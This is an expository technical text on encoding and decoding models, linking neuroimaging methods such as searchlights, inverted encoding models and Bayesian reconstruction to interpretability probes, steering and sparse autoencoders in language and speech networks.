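Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest avoiding these difficulties by interpreting only a decoder's accuracy. To locate the information, a researcher can fit a separate decoder to each small neighbourhood of voxels, a method called a *searchlight*. The resulting map is easier to interpret because every location gets the same test, but its resolution is limited by the size of the neighbourhood.

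### Logistic and difference-of-means directions

Researchers who study language models face the same choice when they look for a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to a feature. They can fit a logistic classifier and take its weights, or they can compute the *difference of means*, which is the average activity over examples that have the feature minus the average over examples that don't.

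The difference of means is a pattern. An encoding model with category as its only feature predicts these same averages, so the difference between its predictions for the two categories is exactly this direction. The logistic direction consists of weights. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same covariances, Σ, in both categories, the best weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages and ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying w by Σ recovers the difference of means, and so, apart from its overall scale, does Haufe and colleagues' correction.

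In the two-unit example, let s be 1 for nouns and −1 for other words. The difference of means is (2, 0). If a₂ has its own noise with a variance of 0.1, the formula gives logistic weights of 22 and −20, close to the direction (1, −1). The logistic direction is better for detecting nouns. Without the extra noise, and with n normally distributed, it is always right, whereas the difference of means uses only a₁ and is right 84 per cent of the time.

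The difference of means should work better for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a network's activity while it runs to change its output. A word that isn't a noun and has an n of 0.5 has activity (−0.5, 0.5). Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), gives (1.5, 0.5), exactly the activity of a noun with the same n. Adding the logistic direction, (1, −1), gives (0.5, −0.5), which the probe also classifies as a noun, but n has fallen from 0.5 to −0.5. If n is another feature that the network represents rather than noise, for example how formal the text is, steering with the logistic direction changes that feature too.

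Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction in *The Geometry of Truth*, using true and false statements. Difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other probes, and their directions influenced the language model's output more than the other probes' directions did. To classify data like the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiplied the difference of means by the inverse covariance, as in the formula above.

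*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, made a broader comparison, using hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The difference of means and a linear probe trained as a logistic classifier were about equally good at detecting concepts, but the difference of means was better for steering. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt steered it much better than either. The difference of means' advantage over the probe in steering fits the theory, which also predicts that the probe should be better at detection if it has enough data to learn how thousands of units vary together. With few examples per concept, the simpler average can be just as accurate.

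A penalty also makes the two directions more similar. In the ridge formula, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀF, λI dominates when λ is very large, and W becomes proportional to AᵀF. For two categories, with the average activity subtracted, AᵀF points along the difference between the category means. A heavily penalised probe may therefore be closer to a pattern than to the best weights for detection.

### Bayes' rule

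An encoding model becomes a decoder through Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities in the light of evidence:

p(s | a) ∝ p(a | s) p(s)

Now s stands for a whole stimulus, or its features, and a stands for the measured activity. The encoding model gives the *likelihood*, p(a | s), which is the probability of that activity if s were the stimulus. The *prior*, p(s), measures how common s is and does not depend on the brain. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the *posterior*, p(s | a).

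Suppose an encoding model predicts that a voxel's activity will be 2 for a cat and 0 for a dog, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The measured activity is 1.2, which is closer to the prediction for a cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, the posterior probability of a cat is 60 per cent. If dogs are nine times as common as cats, it is 14 per cent. The same activity and encoding model lead to opposite answers because the priors differ.

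With many voxels, the likelihood also has to include the covariance of their noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the same for two categories, Bayes' rule gives the probability of category 1 as a logistic function of a weighted sum of the voxel responses. The weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean responses that the encoding model predicts for the two categories and Σ is the noise covariance. The prior affects only the constant added to the weighted sum.

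Bayes' rule can in principle also turn a decoder into an encoding model, since p(a | s) ∝ p(s | a) p(a). Naselaris and colleagues explain that this is hard to do from data. A researcher can show one photograph many times and record how the responses vary, but the reverse would require collecting all the stimuli that evoke one exact pattern of activity, which noise makes nearly impossible. Haufe and colleagues' correction is possible because it estimates only the average linear relation between activity and the decoder's output, which can be computed from the covariances of the recorded activity.

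### Detail that comes from the prior

The prior matters most when the possible answers are as varied as photographs or sentences. *Encoding Models in Neuroimaging* (Soto and Ashby, 2023) describes how Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues reconstructed photographs from fMRI data in 2009 using three different priors. With a flat prior, which treats every possible image as equally likely, the objects in the reconstructions were unrecognisable. A prior based on general statistics of natural images made the results look more natural, but the objects still couldn't be identified. The third prior gave equal probability to each of six million photographs in a database and zero probability to every other image. The resulting reconstructions shared the originals' layout and kind of content.

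With the third prior, every reconstruction is a real photograph, so it is sharp and full of plausible objects however little information the activity contains. Choosing one of six million photographs takes at most 22.5 bits, while an uncompressed greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 shades takes 131,072 bits, so most of the visible detail comes from the database.

Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth (2023) applied the same idea to language in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted an encoding model for each person that predicted each voxel's activity from features of an early GPT language model. To decode a new story, they kept a list of candidate word sequences. A language model proposed likely next words for each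 candidate, and the encoding model predicted the activity each extended sequence should evoke. The sequences whose predictions best matched the recordings stayed on the list.

The language model acts as the prior by restricting the candidates to fluent English, so it can also add details that the brain activity does not contain. For "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". It got the topic right but changed "I" to "she" and added the claim about learning to drive.

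To test whether the brain recordings contributed anything, Tang and colleagues compared the decoded text with text that the language model produced without the recordings. Both were equally fluent, so fluency couldn't explain a difference. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the decoded text was significantly closer to the story than expected by chance at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points, though the exact words were usually wrong. These results are good evidence that the recordings contained information about meaning, but a single decoded phrase doesn't reliably show what the person heard.

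The decoder also recovered some of the meaning of stories people imagined telling and silent films they watched. When two stories played at once, it mostly decoded the one the person was attending to. Decoders trained on other people's recordings did poorly, and people could disrupt decoding by naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Because the same language model was available in all these conditions, the differences in decoding must come from the recordings and the encoding models.

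### Inverted encoding models

In an *inverted encoding model*, the researcher uses an encoding model to reconstruct its own features from new activity, without a prior. The features are usually the responses of imaginary *channels*. For orientation, there might be eight channels, each responding most to a different angle and less to angles further away. The researcher calculates the channels' responses to the training stimuli, enters them in F, and fits the weights B as usual. Since A_new ≈ F_new B, the channel responses to new stimuli are

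F̂_new = A_new Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹

provided that there are at least as many voxels as channels. The result is typically a curve with a peak at the orientation of the stimulus.

Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write in *BrainIAK*, a description of fMRI analysis software, that an inverted encoding model trained on orientations of 120° and 150° can identify one of 142°. It may also need less data than an ordinary classifier, because its assumptions about the channels restrict the possible answers. Ester, Sprague and Serences, in a study described by Soto and Ashby, used nine orientation channels to look for a remembered orientation after the stimulus had disappeared. The reconstructions peaked at the right angle in a broad network of frontal, parietal and occipital regions.

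The basic formula does not use the noise covariance. In the two-unit example, an encoding model with s as its only feature has weights (1, 0), and inverting it gives a₁, which is s plus all the noise. A decoder that uses the covariance would subtract a₂ from a₁ and recover s exactly.

Researchers have mainly disagreed about how to interpret the shape of the curve. It looks like the *tuning curve* of a neuron, which shows how strongly it responds to different orientations. Liu, Cable and Gardner found in 2018 that reconstructions were wider for low-contrast stripes than for high-contrast ones. Recordings from single neurons show that the width of orientation tuning doesn't depend on contrast, and simulations suggested that the extra width came from a weaker signal relative to the noise. In *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*,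 Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) replied that the method was meant to show how a whole population represents the stimulus and was never suited to measuring the tuning of single neurons.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, argued that the shape of a reconstructed curve depends on the researcher's choice of channels. The feature fallacy therefore applies to reconstructions too. If another researcher replaces the channel responses F with FP, where P is any invertible matrix, the fitted weights become P⁻¹B and the predictions stay the same, but the reconstruction becomes F̂P.

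For example, three channels tuned to 0°, 60° and 120° might give the reconstruction (0, 1, 0) for a 60° stimulus. Replacing each channel with the sum of the other two changes the reconstruction to (1, 0, 1), which has a dip at 60° instead of a peak.

Gardner and Liu demonstrated the problem with simulated data from 100 voxels. Every simulated neuron had a tuning curve with one peak, but they gave each channel two peaks about 67° apart. The reconstruction also had two peaks when there was little noise, but only one when there was more. Although only the noise differed, a researcher comparing the two conditions might conclude that the population had changed how it represented orientation.

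Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) replied in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* that the reconstruction is uniquely determined once the researcher has specified the model's channels. They also emphasised that most studies use the same model to compare reconstructions between conditions. They simulated two conditions in which the neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one as in the other. The reconstruction was larger in the condition with stronger responses, whether the channels had one peak or two.

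This is a good defence of comparisons of overall strength, because if F̂ is 1.8 times as large in one condition, F̂P is too, whatever P is. It is much weaker for comparisons of width, because P can change the shape of the curve completely, and noise can change the width even when the channels stay the same. Channels modelled on known neurons are a more reasonable choice than random ones, but the reconstruction still doesn't measure tuning. The same caution applies to images of spatial attention. *Attention modulates stimulus representations in neural feature dimension maps*, for instance, reconstructed stimulus positions from 37 identical round filters, so the smoothness of its images partly reflects the filters' shape.

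Gardner and Liu recommend reconstructing the stimulus with Bayes' rule instead of reconstructing the channels. In their simulations, the posterior probability had a single peak at the true orientation even when the channels had two, and its width showed how uncertain the orientation was. The posterior doesn't change with P because it depends on the channels only through the activity they predict. Soto and Ashby add that the posterior can still be wrong if the encoding model leaves out something important, such as the effect of contrast on noise.

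### Five questions for comparing the two directions

Naselaris and colleagues compared encoding and decoding models on five questions that researchers commonly ask about a brain region.

| Question | Preferred model |
|---|---|
| Does the region contain information about certain features? | Either |
| Is that information important for behaviour? | Decoding |
| Which regions contain more information about the features? | Either |
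| Which features does one region preferentially represent? | Encoding |
| What is the complete list of features that the region represents? | Encoding only |

The preference for decoding in questions about behaviour is justified because a decoder's output has the same form as a person's answer. Soto and Ashby describe a study in which Walther and colleagues compared the mistakes that people and decoders made when sorting natural scenes. Decoders that used the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to pictures of places, mixed up similar kinds of scene to people. The mistakes of decoders that used V1 did not correlate significantly with people's.

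Encoding and decoding models can lead to different conclusions about which region contains more information. Suppose every voxel's activity is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. An encoding model explains 20 per cent of the variance in each voxel, however many voxels the region has. A decoder is right 69 per cent of the time with one voxel and 98 per cent of the time with 16. A region with more voxels therefore contains more information in total, but its individual voxels are no more informative. Which model is suitable depends on whether the researcher wants to compare total information or information per voxel.

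The argument for encoding models on the fourth question is that they score every feature set by how well it predicts the same activity. But decoders can reveal more about how a region represents a feature than this argument suggests. For example, a researcher can train a decoder to recognise objects from one angle and test it on the same objects from another. Soto and Ashby explain that success is evidence against a code completely specific to the viewing angle. It does not prove that the code is independent of angle, partly because a voxel averages over many neurons and may respond more uniformly across angles than the individual neurons do.

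Bayes' rule connects the two directions, so a full account of p(s | a), together with the distributions of stimuli and activity, would determine p(a | s). Mathematically, then, encoding models are not the only way to get a complete description. Even a linear decoder can be used to measure what it leaves unexplained. In the two-unit example, the decoder's pattern, (1, 0), accounts for 1 of the units' total variance of 3, leaving two thirds that s doesn't explain. An encoding model would give the same figure. The advantage of encoding models is practical, since they measure the unexplained variance automatically, while a decoder requires an extra step that researchers often omit.

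An encoding model that predicts only average responses is also incomplete, even if it reaches the noise ceiling. The two-unit region has the same best encoding weights for s, (1, 0), and the same R² as a region in which the noise in a₂ is independent of the noise in a₁. But a decoder is always right in the two-unit region and right only 84 per cent of the time in the other. To capture this difference, an encoding model must include the covariance of the noise between units. Naselaris and colleagues include it in their general formula, but researchers who fit one voxel at a time usually leave it out.

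## Encoding models of artificial networks

An artificial network normally produces exactly the same activations every time it receives the same input. The noise ceiling for an encoding model of a network is therefore an R² of 1, and any variance the model leaves unexplained must come from something about the input that its features miss or that a linear map can't use.

Ivanova and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI researchers fit both decoding and encoding models, and recommended encoding models mainly for comparing feature sets. If two sets are equally easy to decode from a layer but one explains more of the layer's variance, they argued, that set is probably closer to what the layer represents. For example, a layer whose activity varies more with speech sounds than with grammar is closer to a phonetic processor than to a syntactic one. They also warned against comparing sets of very different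 complexity. A list of every letter in every word of a sentence would almost certainly predict activity better than a few grammatical labels, but would reveal little about what the layer represents.

He et al. (2024) noted that encoding models were rare in AI research and suggested another use for them. Researchers could build an encoding model from all the features they know to be present in a layer. The variance left unexplained would then measure how much of the layer's activity those features don't account for.

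### How the encoding probe works

Shen and colleagues developed these ideas into a method in 2026. Besides BERT, they studied wav2vec2, a speech network with twelve layers of 768 units. It divides a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and produces a list of activations for each frame. They compared a base version, trained on 960 hours of unlabeled audiobooks, with a version tuned for speech recognition and one they tuned themselves to identify speakers.

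They described the recordings with five sets of features.

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | One column for each speaker |
| Syntax | The word's grammatical category, its relation to other words, its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its position, plus the depth of the whole tree and the number of words |
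| Lexicon | 100 numbers from fastText, which are the same for a word in every context |

The researchers used ridge regression to predict a layer's activity from all the sets together and measured the unexplained variance on held-out data. They then removed one set, refitted the model with a newly chosen penalty, and measured how much the unexplained variance rose. As in variance partitioning, the rise is the variance that only the removed set explains. The sets' contributions are comparable because they are all shares of the same variance.

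Removing a set also leaves the model with fewer inputs, which could affect the fit. To check this, Shen and colleagues kept the set but shuffled its rows so that they no longer matched the activity. The results were almost the same.

### Speaker identity and speech sounds

The researchers began with decoding probes. In the base version of wav2vec2, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at the layer where accuracy was highest. Both figures are *balanced* accuracies, which average the accuracies for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

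These scores don't show whether speaker identity is more prominent in the network than speech sounds. The tasks have different numbers of categories and may differ in difficulty for other reasons, such as the speaker staying the same throughout a recording while the sound changes several times a second. An automatic tool also labeled the sounds, and any mistakes it made would lower only the speech-sound score. Correcting for these differences wouldn't make the scores comparable as measures of prominence, because accuracy reflects how reliably a probe can read a feature, not how much of the activity varies with it.

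The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking. In both the base version and the speech-recognition version, Shen and colleagues found that removing acoustics or phonetics raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did. Tuning for speech recognition further reduced the speaker's contribution and, in the upper layers, increased that of phonetics.

The two kinds of probe differed most in the version tuned to identify speakers. From about the seventh layer upwards, removing acoustics or phonetics from the encoding model had almost no effect on the unexplained variance, while removing the speaker raised it close to 1. The full encoding model explained nearly all the variance in the top four layers, yet decoding probes could still identify speech sounds from these layers well above the baseline.

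An encoding model with one column for each speaker can at best predict the network's average activity for each speaker. If this explains nearly all the variance, the activity must be almost the same whatever the speaker is saying. But small differences may be enough for a decoder. Suppose one unit has an activity of 10 for speaker A and −10 for speaker B, and another has 0.1 for vowels and −0.1 for consonants. The difference between vowels and consonants accounts for 0.01 per cent of the total variance in the two units, but a decoder that reads the second unit can tell them apart every time.

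This result may not apply to speaker-identification networks in general. Shen and colleagues tuned their version on the same collection of recordings they used for the analysis. Another version they tested, tuned on a different collection, looked much like the base network. They suggest that the mismatch between recordings or a difference in the tuning procedure could explain this.

Overlap between feature sets could also have hidden part of the speaker's contribution in the other versions, because the method attributes to each set only the variance that the other sets cannot explain. Overlap with the acoustic and phonetic sets is unlikely to have mattered much. A linear classifier that used both sets identified the speaker only 7.1 per cent of the time, though this was better than the roughly 0.4 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common speaker.

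### Grammar and word identity

A word's identity often reveals its grammatical category, so Shen and colleagues also used the method to test whether networks represent grammar or only the identity of words. Conditional probing can test this for one feature at a time, while an encoding probe can compare several sets of features in one model.

In BERT and the base and speech-recognition versions of wav2vec2, removing the lexicon from the encoding model raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did. But removing syntax always raised it too, even with the lexicon still included. Both increases were larger in BERT than in the speech networks. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks contain syntactic information beyond what the words provide.

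This conclusion depends on what counts as syntax, because the syntax set includes a word's position and the length of the sentence. Like GPT-2 XL, BERT receives information about position in its input, so some of its activity should vary with position whether or not it represents grammar. Removing only the grammatical categories would have tested more directly whether BERT represents them.

### How the choice of features affects the result

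The size of a feature set also affects its measured contribution. Shen and colleagues tested this by compressing the 100 lexical numbers into fewer dimensions that kept as much of their variation as possible. With 25 dimensions, as many as in the acoustic set, the lexical set kept on average about 57 per cent of its contribution to the base version of wav2vec2, and with 10 it kept about 29 per cent. A ranking of lexicon above acoustics or syntax could therefore partly reflect how many numbers the researchers used to describe each.

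How much variance a single feature explains depends on which numbers are used to describe it. The researchers described each speech sound either by the probabilities of all the possible sounds or by the most likely sound alone. The probabilities explained more variance, probably because they preserve information about sounds that are hard to tell apart.

For this reason, Shen and colleagues have more confidence in comparisons of one feature set across networks than in comparisons between feature sets. The finding that tuning for speech recognition increased the contribution of phonetics in the upper layers is relatively secure, since the phonetic features were the same for both versions of the network, but the finding that words contribute more than grammar is much less secure because it compares different feature sets.

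### When the control is imperfect

A more serious problem arises if the lexical features don't fully describe the words. Grammatical category may then explain some of the variance that is due to word identity, and so appear to contribute independently.

Suppose a unit's activity follows some property of words exactly, and grammatical category has a correlation of 0.8 with this property but no effect on the unit. A researcher controls for the property with a measure that equals the property plus random error of the same variance. This measure explains 50 per cent of the unit's variance. Adding category to the model raises the figure to 74 per cent, so category seems to contribute 24 percentage points. It would still seem to contribute 5 points if the error had only a quarter of the property's variance, and would contribute nothing if the measure had no error.

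Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied the same problem in the social sciences. They found that false positives were most common when samples were large and measures moderately reliable, with error rates approaching 100 per cent in some cases. The extra variance that category explains is a real consequence of the correlations in the data, so collecting more data makes it easier to detect. The encoding probes used about 180,000 examples for text and 230,000 for speech, so even a small contribution of this kind could look highly reliable.

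There is some evidence that fastText is an imperfect control here. Shen and colleagues' linear classifier predicted grammatical category from the fastText numbers with only 62.8 per cent accuracy. They take the generally low scores for predicting syntactic features from fastText as a sign that the fastText and syntax sets overlap little. But Pimentel and colleagues, who used more flexible probes, found that fastText removed most of the uncertainty about a word's category. A linear map from 100 fastText numbers therefore probably misses much of what a word's identity reveals about its category, and the syntax set can supply that missing information.

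A better control would have a separate column for each word, so that a linear model could fit each word's average activity. Any further contribution from grammatical category would have to come from words that appear in more than one category, such as "love". This control would require many examples of each word and, like conditional probing, would attribute no activity to grammar for words whose category never varies. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that explicitly account for measurement error.

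### Explained variance and importance

Even with perfect controls, explained variance doesn't show how much a feature matters to the network. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a feature determines one direction in the layer's activity, a weighted sum of the units in which all the weights are equal. A probe with these weights reads the feature perfectly, but the feature explains only 1/768, or about 0.13 per cent, of the variance in the layer's activity. It explains the same share of each unit's variance, so a researcher who examined one unit at a time could easily miss it.

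Later layers might still depend heavily on this feature. A signal that varies between −0.1 and 0.1, multiplied by a weight of 50, has the same effect as a signal that varies between −5 and 5, multiplied by a weight of 1. In a brain, noise could drown out such a small signal before later regions amplified it. An artificial network calculates its activations almost exactly, so small signals remain usable as long as other features don't interfere with them.

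Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how far variance and importance can diverge in trained networks. They trained small networks to output two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The features were statistically independent, and each determined exactly one output, so they were equally important to the networks' behaviour.

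The networks learned both tasks perfectly, including on held-out inputs. The researchers fitted an encoding model for each feature to the last layer before the outputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent. The network computes both answers from this layer with a linear classifier, so linear probes could read both features perfectly. A researcher who ranked the features by explained variance would wrongly conclude that the hard one hardly mattered.

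To confirm that the network used the patterns they had found, Lampinen and colleagues changed its activity by adding or subtracting a multiple of each feature's difference of means. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every test input. The answer about the other feature was affected only when they made an extremely large change along the hard feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy one, as expected, since the hard feature accounts for less of the variance in activity.

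### Why some features occupy more variance

Part of the difference comes from the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy one first, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing long after the network has mastered it. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear.

The other reason is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The two methods produce different activity, and a single column for the final answer can't capture all of it. The researchers therefore fitted another encoding model with a column for every possible combination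 of the four inputs behind the hard feature. When the network had learned the hard feature first, this larger set explained about as much variance as the easy feature did. When it had learned both at once, the larger set still explained much less.

A feature present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network computed both perfectly. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier generally explained more variance in the layer before the output.

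The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In image networks trained to report an object's colour, shape and texture, colour was always the easiest to learn. It explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but in ResNets, which have connections that bypass some layers, shape explained the most. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias just by giving more weight to difficult features.

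Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label equally related to the easy and hard features. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Explained variance may therefore be a reasonable guide to which of a layer's features further training will use, even if it is a poor guide to which ones the existing network uses.

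Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure that ignored variance would create another bias, because many directions in the activity are only noise. In their small network, which has two outputs, only two directions in the last layer affect behaviour. They recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the features behind each part of it. In this network, for example, a researcher would notice that the easy feature can't explain the second output. This approach is much harder to apply to a language model, which can do more things than anyone could list.

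They also describe an extreme case, *homomorphic encryption*, in which neither kind of linear model would be much use. This method lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer uses the information at every step, but the format is designed to be unreadable. The method is too slow for many uses, which may be a hint that practical constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats.

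### Predicting activity from written descriptions

The features in an encoding model can also come from a description in ordinary language. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested such descriptions of individual units. One language model described what a unit responds to, as researchers also have models do for the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model then estimated the unit's activity for each token of a text from the description alone. They scored each description by how closely these estimates matched the unit's real activity, usually measured by correlation.

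This is an encoding model in which the language model turns the text into a feature by rating how well each token fits the description. It penalises descriptions that cover only part of what a unit does. Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 for ten weather words and ten French words in a 100-word text, and 0 for the rest. Every word that fits the description "weather words" activates the unit, but the description predicts none of the activity for French words. The correlation between simulated and real activity is 0.67, so R² is 0.44.

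The simpler test for a sparse autoencoder's features follows the same principle. A language model only marks the texts that fit a description, which requires less precise judgements but doesn't test whether the description predicts how strongly the feature responds. With either test, a low score could mean that the description is wrong or that the language model applied it badly. The feature fallacy also applies to high scores, since the descriptions "weather words" and "words about conditions outdoors" might predict almost the same activity.

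### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder predicts a network's activity from learned features, and the reconstruction error is the variance it leaves unexplained. Training minimises the squared error, which falls most when the autoencoder reproduces high-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may therefore miss features that account for little variance but are important to the network's computations.

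Such features can exist even when the error is very small. An R² of 0.98 leaves 2 per cent of the variance unexplained. In the earlier example of 768 uncorrelated units, that amounts to about 15 directions, and each could contain a feature that a probe would decode perfectly.

A low error also doesn't show that the learned features correspond to anything meaningful. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained sparse autoencoders on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", for which they knew that each feature should be a particular word in a particular position. Their feature score measured how often a learned feature was more active when its word was in the right position than when it wasn't. For ModernBERT, a newer network of the same type as BERT, an ordinary sparse autoencoder had a slightly better reconstruction than one trained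 with labels for the correct features (an R² of 0.980 compared with 0.968), but a much lower feature score (72.5 per cent compared with 99.99 per cent).

### Building probes from a filler-role model

Zhang and McCoy also built an encoding model based on an older theory of how lists of numbers can represent structure. A sum of word features can't distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", because both sentences contain the same words. The theory separates each word, called a *filler*, from its *role*, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers, and the model multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in its role's list.

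Suppose "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying "actor" by the subject role gives a table with 1 and 2 in the first column and zeros in the second. Multiplying "chef" by the object role gives a table with 3 and 1 in the second column. Their sum represents the first sentence, and swapping the two columns gives the other sentence. The verb has a role too, omitted here. A linear map turns the resulting table into predicted activity:

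Â = W · Σ (filler × role) + b

W is a table of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts W, b, and the numbers for the fillers and roles to minimize the squared error.

The researchers built sentences from five verbs and 77 occupations, which served as subjects and objects. The model's R² was above 0.90 for three networks designed to summarise text as a list of numbers. It was above 0.60 for three large language models, using their activity at the full stop. The sentences all have the same simple structure, and the researchers specified the roles in advance, so these figures don't show how well the model would work for ordinary text.

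A high R² is also weak evidence for filler-role structure in particular. An ordinary encoding model with a separate column for each combination of word and role could make all the same predictions. The filler-role model is more restrictive because it uses the same numbers for "chef" as subject and as object. It can therefore predict activity for a combination missing from the training data, which the ordinary model can't. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some combinations out of the training data and found that the predictions extended to them. This is better evidence for the theory than the R² values.

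Zhang and McCoy derived decoding probes from the fitted model without training them separately. They reversed the linear map to recover an approximate table, extracted the filler for the chosen role, and compared it with the numbers for each word. These steps are all linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. The derived probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the activity. The probes for subjects and objects used the same filler numbers, which suggests that the networks represent a word in related ways in both roles.

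Sparse autoencoders derived in a similar way had an average R² of 0.96. For the three language models, R² was at least 0.98, far above the minimum of 0.60 reported for predictions from the sentences. The sparse autoencoder can score higher because it measures how strongly each feature is present in the activity it reconstructs, while the filler-role model is given only which words are in the sentence.

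The researchers also tested the model on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. Its R² averaged 0.94. When they replaced a network's activity with the model's predictions, the network still gave the right answer 99.97 per cent of the time. The unexplained 6 per cent of the variance therefore made almost no difference to these tasks, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a feature that explained around 5 per cent of the variance determined half of the output.

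For some of these networks, linear probes couldn't recover the numbers at every position, although the encoding model's predictions were good enough for the network to do its task. To see how this can happen, suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and a unit's activity is x + 2y. An encoding model with both features explains all the variance. The activity also identifies both values, since 0, 1, 2 and 3 each correspond to one combination. But x is 1 when the activity is 1 or 3 and 0 when it is 0 or 2, so a linear probe with a single threshold can be right about x at most 75 per cent of the time.

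## Testing whether the system uses the feature

Linear probes can miss information that a network needs, as they did in some of Zhang and McCoy's networks, and can find information that a network never uses. Neither a probe's accuracy nor an encoding model's R² shows whether a system uses a feature, because both methods only observe the activity. To test this, researchers compare the activity with behaviour, or change the activity and observe the effect.

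### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named a common inference in neuroscience the *decoder's dictum*. The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues, who use roughly the functional definition of representation given earlier, think the dictum is false.

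As they reconstruct it, the case for the dictum starts from the idea that later neurons must be able to read whatever a population of neurons represents. It then relies on the earlier argument that a linear classifier can stand in for those later neurons.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the comparison between the classifier and the later neurons. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because fitting gives a classifier the weights that best separate the researcher's conditions, so it will use any difference between them, including differences that no neuron responds to. The dispute over orientation decoding in V1 is one of their main examples, because researchers couldn't agree on what the decoders were using even in an area they understood well.

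Their example of visual motion is more damaging. Most neurons in area MT+, which specialises in motion, respond to the direction of movement, but fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI, accuracy was 86 per cent in V1 and only 65 per cent in MT+. Other researchers traced the difference to a bias in how voxels respond to different directions, which is present in V1 to V3 but not in MT+. Choosing the region with the highest decoding accuracy as the one that represents motion would therefore have been a mistake.

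The argument is stronger for fMRI than for artificial networks. No neuron receives voxel signals as input, so a feature that is linearly readable from voxels may not be linearly readable by any neuron. In an artificial network, later layers receive the same activations as the probe, so a successful linear probe is good evidence that they could read the feature. But as with fMRI, the probe uses any information that helps it predict the feature, so its success doesn't show that later layers read it.

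### Comparing decoders with behaviour

One reply to Ritchie and colleagues is that a decoder is better evidence if its output predicts what people do. Williams and colleagues tested this with fMRI while people tried to tell shapes apart. Decoders could identify the shape's category from activity in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. In the later area, decoding worked when people answered correctly but not when they made a mistake. In the early areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later area affected people's answers.

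Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence of representation, but not as sufficient evidence. Suppose an early region contains the category in a tangled form, and a later region untangles it and determines the answer. When the early signal is weak, the later one will be weak too, so a decoder fitted to the early region will also predict mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues point to experiments in which activity in V1 predicted whether people perceived a visual illusion, and suggest that V1 affected behaviour by influencing later processing.

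They prefer tests that predict behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. In one such test, Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues measured how far each picture's pattern lay from the classifier's decision boundary, the line separating the patterns it assigns to one category from those it assigns to the other. According to a long-standing psychological theory, people decide faster when the evidence is further from the boundary between two answers. Consistent with this theory, people categorised a picture faster when its pattern was further from the classifier's boundary. In another study, Sha and colleagues asked people how similar various animals and objects were, and compared the answers with the similarity of the brain's responses. Where the two agreed, a gradual scale from inanimate to animate described the activity best, not a sharp division.

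A correlation with reaction time is harder to explain away than accuracy, because it depends on the format of the information as well as its presence. But it is still a correlation. If one region uses the patterns to make the decision and sends a copy to a second region that plays no part in it, the distances in the second region will predict reaction times equally well. Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that these studies settle what the brain represents.

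### Causal conclusions from encoding and decoding models

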